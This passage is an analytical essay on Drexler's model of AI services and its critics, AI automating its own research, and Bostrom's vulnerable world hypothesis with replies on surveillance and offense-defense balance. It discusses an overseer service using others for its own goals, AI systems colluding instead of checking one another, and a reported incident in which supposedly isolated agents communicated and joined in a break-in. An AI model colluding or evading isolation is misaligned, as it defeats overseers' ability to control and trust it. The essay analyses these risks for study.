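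By 2026, demand for AI agents was clear. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, said that was the year programming with agents really took off at OpenAI, as it had almost everywhere else. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now publishes a measure of how well it oversees the agents working on its own systems.

Neither Willison nor Anthropic was discussing Drexler, and the popularity of agents does not by itself count against him, because his model always included agents that perform a limited task. An agent asked to fix a bug is done once the bug is fixed, though it may choose dozens of steps along the way, including which files to read. Those choices bear on Alexander's question of whether AI could keep solving hard problems without deciding for itself where to look next. In programming, at least, developers have found it useful to let the system decide.

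Better evidence on open-ended goals would come from companies that give a system a goal with no natural end, such as running a business for profit, and stop approving its plans. If they regularly beat competitors whose managers still approve plans, Ngo was right about the pressure to remove people from decisions, which cannot be determined from the number of agents in use.

### Recursive improvement through automated research

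Drexler's claim that AI would speed up its own development through ordinary research met less resistance. Ngo accepted that services could help improve AI, but expected agents to overtake them eventually, because an agent would have a more efficient internal structure and would try harder to improve itself. Alexander took Drexler to mean that human researchers would still have to put the results together. He wrote that automating every part of AI research might be possible in theory, but would be an odd project and nobody's first choice.

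AI companies now discuss recursive self-improvement openly. Willison noted that OpenAI had published two pieces about it on the same day, one of which used the abbreviation "RSI" without spelling it out.

Drexler returned to the subject in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay that begins with an example from neural network training. To train a network, a program has to calculate how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would affect the error. Researchers once worked out the formulas by hand for each family of models. Software such as Theano automated this work, which allowed many more people to use neural networks. Theano had no general intelligence, but it removed an obstacle, and the research it made easier led to better tools. Drexler writes that removing one obstacle brings only a modest gain, but removing all of them would be a revolution. He now sees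 a large role for language models in this process because they can write code, use other tools and help to train other models.

The best figures on how far this has gone come from Anthropic. Its September 2026 paper, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

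The share of a project's work that AI does is different from how much faster the project goes. If a project takes 100 days and AI instantly finishes 26 days' worth of the work, the other 74 days remain, so the project goes only about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if AI also helps people with the work they still lead, or smaller if the AI's work needs a lot of checking.

METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate how fast its models were improving. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not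 be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra progress, the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

The estimate is uncertain for other reasons too. When METR included models from all developers in the benchmark analysis, the speed-up was 1.4 times instead of 1.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers cannot check how METR weighed it. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

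Anthropic and METR were not testing Drexler's model, but their findings fit his account of how AI helps improve AI. Claude works alongside people and other software on research that produces a new model, and does not rewrite itself while it runs. The findings fit less well with his original picture of the AI systems involved, because one general model does much of the work instead of a collection of narrow tools.

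Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet." As Claude does more of the work, Drexler's picture and the older one become more alike. If one model did all the research on its successor, Drexler could call it automated research and his critics could call it a machine improving itself. The practical difference would be whether people still set the goals and could inspect the results.

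A single doubling of the pace is also weak evidence of recursion, which requires faster progress to accelerate progress further. The evidence would be much stronger if METR or others repeated the measurement over several generations of models at more than one company, allowed for growth in staff and computing power, and found that the pace kept rising as AI took over more of the research.

### Whether many systems check one another or act together

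The critics had less to say about Drexler's hope that AI systems could keep one another honest. Hanson noted that the critics all seemed to agree with Drexler that people can see and control the connections between services more easily than what happens inside them. For instance, someone monitoring a service could look at which other services it calls.

Ngo worried about the service that would direct the others. For each new task, this overseer would have to choose and combine the right services, which would take broad knowledge of the world, great skill at planning, and enough time to see a complex plan through. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services as well. The disagreement would then be about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one, which repeats the dispute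 about specialised systems.

A reader of Drexler's 2023 reassessment found a gap in the argument that a group of agents need not behave as one agent. The prisoner's dilemma proves that some groups do not, but not that a system of AI services would be among them. Drexler's proposal against collusion is more useful here than that proof, because it gives developers ways to keep the systems apart. He thought language models had made this easier, because developers can vary them through instructions as well as training and can choose whether to let them communicate.

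They may find that choice hard to enforce. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and acted together in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that developers cannot assume agents are isolated just because they intended them to be. The report was not about Drexler's proposal, and the incident does not show that the proposal would fail if developers carried it out properly, because it is meant to prevent agents from communicating.

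A direct test would have AI systems check one another's work and reward them for letting errors through. Researchers could then vary how similar the systems are, whether they can communicate and how much they remember, and count how often a critic still reports the error. The results would affect cost as well as safety. A company could set up the checks by itself if differently trained models from one developer are diverse enough, but it would need to let competitors' systems inspect its work if the critics have to come from rival developers.

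## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and its critics

Drexler's plan for defence included continuously monitoring what hostile actors could physically do. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asked how far such monitoring might have to go if a new technology let almost anyone destroy a city. He posted a working version on his website in 2018, and *Global Policy* published the final paper in November 2019. The main definitions stayed the same, but at least one passage became milder. An early reader quoted a line about "preemptive assassination" of people likely to attack a city, but the wording in the published paper is "preemptive incarceration".

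### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies), and some have been grey (technologies that do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution.

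Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A government ban on physics would have left many clever people guessing at the reason. If 100 people know a secret and each has a 5% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them does is over 99%.

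After the first few explosions, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute anyone who has the banned materials. In reality, the physics of fission prevented most people from getting the bomb, and no policy could have done so if the physics had been different.

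### The exact claim

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop a person or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99% of people strongly oppose it. Second, global governance is limited, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary widely. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

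Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts more than a decade. In 2019, 15% of the population was about 1.15 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know what would justify drastic measures. He thought even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

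The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because a vulnerable world could still survive by leaving the default condition. Bostrom does not argue that the hypothesis is true. He considers that an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause devastation with it, as in the example of "easy nukes". Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb, but if those people could make a germ that kills billions, one success anywhere would be enough to cause devastation. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. That would be over 7,700 people in a world of 7.7 billion, and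 with an easy enough bomb they could devastate civilisation even if each acted alone.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike", a version of the Cold War in which missile submarines are easy to track and whichever superpower attacks first survives. Both sides are then under pressure to strike early, like the two nuclear powers in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of structural risk.

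In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to a disaster. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory could cause this disaster, and it could happen without anyone intending it.

Type-0 covers technologies with a hidden risk that causes devastation by accident. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. The chance of this is negligible according to analysis, but the analysis could be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, and 8 at most. The yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.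 A decade earlier, scientists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation and not the atmosphere one.

### Why restraint and better motives are not enough

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world, and finds limited promise in the first two, restricting technology and changing people's motives. A complete halt to technological development would require nearly everyone to stop inventing things, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. But he favours slowing particular dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For instance, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy is not worth making nuclear weapons easier to build.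 This approach can delay the danger, but it is not a solution if the defence remains much harder to develop than the weapon.

Changing motives works best when only a few actors matter. "Safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the two powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives does little against Type-1 threats, because a single remaining fanatic may be enough to cause the devastation. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%.

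He doesn't show how he got these figures, but a simple calculation reproduces them. Suppose nobody knows how many destroyers it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology, and that the number is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. Suppose also that the residual is 1,000 people, the top of the range, so that devastation follows in every case. Cutting the residual to 500 prevents devastation only if it would take more than 500 destroyers. On a log scale, that part of the range is log10(2)/3 of the whole, or about 10%. If the range covers k orders of magnitude, the fraction is log10(2)/k, or about 5% when k = 6.

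A range of three orders of magnitude also fits Bostrom's example. He supposes that if a technology lets an average person kill a million people, it might, with roughly equal probability, let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Reaching 1.15 billion deaths would take about 1,150 attackers if each killed a million people, but only one attacker who could kill everyone.

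The size of the residual matters a good deal, though. If it were ten people instead of 1,000, devastation would follow in only a third of cases, and halving the number would remove about 30% of this smaller risk. If it were 100,000, halving it would not reduce the risk.

To illustrate a Type-2b vulnerability, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that the required saving rose to 2%, this would help only with technologies whose private benefit lies between the two figures.

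### Policing, global governance and the price of watching everyone

This leaves preventive policing and global governance. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die, so the police would have to catch a Type-1 attacker before the attack. But a government that can watch all its citizens can still launch a first strike, and Bostrom notes that strong state control may have made past wars bloodier. Preventing Type-2a threats therefore requires an institution that can make states cooperate. Some threats require both remedies. If one germ could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

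Bostrom also does not trust states to cooperate once the danger is obvious. During the Cold War, both sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, and getting rid of most of the weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament.

Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" reviews it and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of all the ways people could use such a system.

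Bostrom writes that if this monitoring cost around $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. That is true only if GDP per head is above $14,000. In 2019, about 7.7 billion people produced roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, or $11,400 each. The total cost would have been nearly $1.1 trillion, or 1.2% of GDP. At purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP was roughly $135 trillion, or $17,500 each, and the same total is 0.8%. The claim therefore holds at purchasing power parity but narrowly fails at market rates. Market rates are probably the better guide to the cost of cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing power parity is probably better for the wages of local officers.

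This matters little to the argument, because the $140 is a hypothetical price. But a world average hides how much the burden would vary between countries. In a country where GDP per head is $1,000, the system would cost 14% of GDP.

Bostrom argues that such a system might have to exist before anyone knows of a specific threat. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how to kill millions with it. States might therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that somebody might switch it on. As a safeguard, the system could require several independent parties to approve its use. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might keep a government from building a worse one in a panic.

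Bostrom claims only that his hypothesis adds a reason in favour of surveillance and stronger global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He doesn't say what that probability is, and he gives no overall verdict on either policy. He thinks it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer control over who can make DNA to order.

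### Is harm getting easier?

Robin Hanson, who had sided with Drexler on how AI would develop, was more sceptical of Bostrom. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), his November reply to the working version, he noted that many people in technology were warning that guns, germs, planes and computer hacking let small groups do more and more damage. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also cited a remark by the technology writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone today can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague, had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and not found one. The most lethal weapons had become far more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

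All of this is compatible with the published paper, which does not claim that harm has been getting easier. A black ball could come from a single discovery with no trend before it. If nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make, data on lone killers collected up to 1933 would have given no warning. The lack of a trend is therefore a good objection to the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but a weak one to the hypothesis. The drawback for Bostrom is that even a long safe history is little evidence against his hypothesis, so readers have to judge it by how plausible black-ball technologies are.

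Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law". It may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against unlikely disasters that more governance would cause. Bostrom had said almost nothing about the downsides of more governance, on the grounds that people already knew them. Hanson objected that someone looking for new advantages of governance should also look for new disadvantages.

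The sentence he objected to is still in the published version. Bostrom adds there that leaving out the arguments on the other side does not mean they are weak, and he later lists several. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative. This answers the complaint about omitting these arguments better than the one about weighing them. Like drawing a black ball, permanent tyranny is an extreme outcome of unknown probability, and Bostrom gives no way to compare the two.

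### Would surveillance create more destroyers?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković developed the worry about tyranny in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a later reply for *Global Policy*. Ye Wenjie is a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. More surveillance could gradually lead to a totalitarian state, which would then produce more people who want to destroy civilisation. He recommends limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalising the people they have affected.

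A novel can illustrate this mechanism but can't show how common it is, and Ćirković gives no estimate. Aum Shinrikyo, one of the two groups that Bostrom names as having sought nuclear and biological weapons, arose in democratic Japan, though Ćirković's definition might still cover it because he counts totalitarian ideologies as well as regimes. Bostrom's calculation about the residual also limits the worry, because if halving the number of destroyers removes little of the Type-1 risk, doubling it adds little. Totalitarianism remains a danger in itself, and Bostrom accepts that it might be worth risking for protection against Type-1 threats. Ćirković grants that something like the panopticon could be necessary in an unlucky enough world.

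His other proposal is to look into the urn before drawing from it. Researchers would map possible technologies and the links between them, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and find the dangerous ones in advance. He compares this to a car mechanic, who doesn't know every part in detail but knows which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail. A good map would make differential technological development much more useful. It would also raise Szilard's dilemma again, since a map accurate enough to warn people away from an easy bomb might tell somebody how to build one. Bostrom says in a note that risk assessment can itself increase risk.

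### Attack and defence as both sides invest more

A technology that helps attackers may help defenders too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied the effect of both sides investing more in a conflict. They found that in many cases rising investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

In one of their models, a program has N flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The attacker finds A flaws, and the defender finds and repairs D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is A × (N − D)/N. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 10 × 90/100 = 9 usable flaws. The number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, falls back to 9 if each finds 90, and is zero if both find all 100.

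Their model of an invasion shows the same pattern. Suppose a border has ten points with room for one division at each, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it has to spread its forces across all ten. If each side has one division, the attacker meets a tenth of a division, and 0.8 of the attacking division gets through. With two divisions each, 1.2 get through. With five each, the defender has half a division at each point and nothing gets through.

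Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this result. A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there. With enough investment, the defender can cover every point. At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find gaps. An attack achieves something if it gets through at any point, and fails only if it is stopped at all of them. Missile defence probably breaks the second condition, because interceptors get in one another's way before there are enough to cover every point. If each interceptor works 90% of the time, an average of one attacking missile gets through when both sides fire 10, and ten get through when both fire 100.

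"Easy nukes" does not meet the first condition. Bostrom thinks there may never be a technology that protects a city from a nuclear explosion, in which case greater investment in protecting cities would never favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and terrorism for later work. Their result is therefore not a general answer to the hypothesis, but it suggests questions to ask about a new technology, starting with whether a well-prepared defender could stop an attack at all. Seen this way, the panopticon is meant to monitor everyone who might attack, since it is impossible to protect all the possible targets.

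Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, people have to live through the period when attackers have it. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools for finding software flaws might help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. If the tools led both sides to the same flaws, defenders would benefit sooner.

However, a bigger advantage for attackers is not always worse for states. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a later GovAI paper, Dafoe and co-authors model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then need expensive arsenals to keep the peace, and any war is large. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and less costly. This finding offers little reassurance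 about Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, because even a quick war there would be nuclear.

### Publishing dangerous research

AI researchers faced Szilard's dilemma in practice in February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that publication helps defenders prepare, and that attackers could build such a model anyway. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) traced these arguments to computer security and asked whether they apply to AI.

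Publishing a flaw in computer security often helps defenders, because a programmer who learns of it can usually repair it within weeks, and an automatic update delivers the repair to everyone. Defence is harder in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing methods of uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build nuclear bombs but not defend against them.

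Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is often more like the locks, because its misuse exploits social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change this. Software might detect fake voices, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade detection.

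The effect of publishing also depends on who would have made the discovery anyway. A paper helps attackers who could apply the idea but not discover it, since the most capable may not need the paper and the least capable can't use it. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest setting this argument aside and asking what decision researchers would want the whole field to make. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They considered only the effect on misuse, so the other benefits of open science could still justify publication.

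People who work on AI policy still disagree about how well defence can keep up with attacks that use AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, takes the view that defensive technology will often be insufficient, particularly against biological attacks, and is therefore much less optimistic about letting powerful models spread widely. It lists this among the main points of disagreement, along with whether countries could agree on a long-term halt to dangerous AI development.
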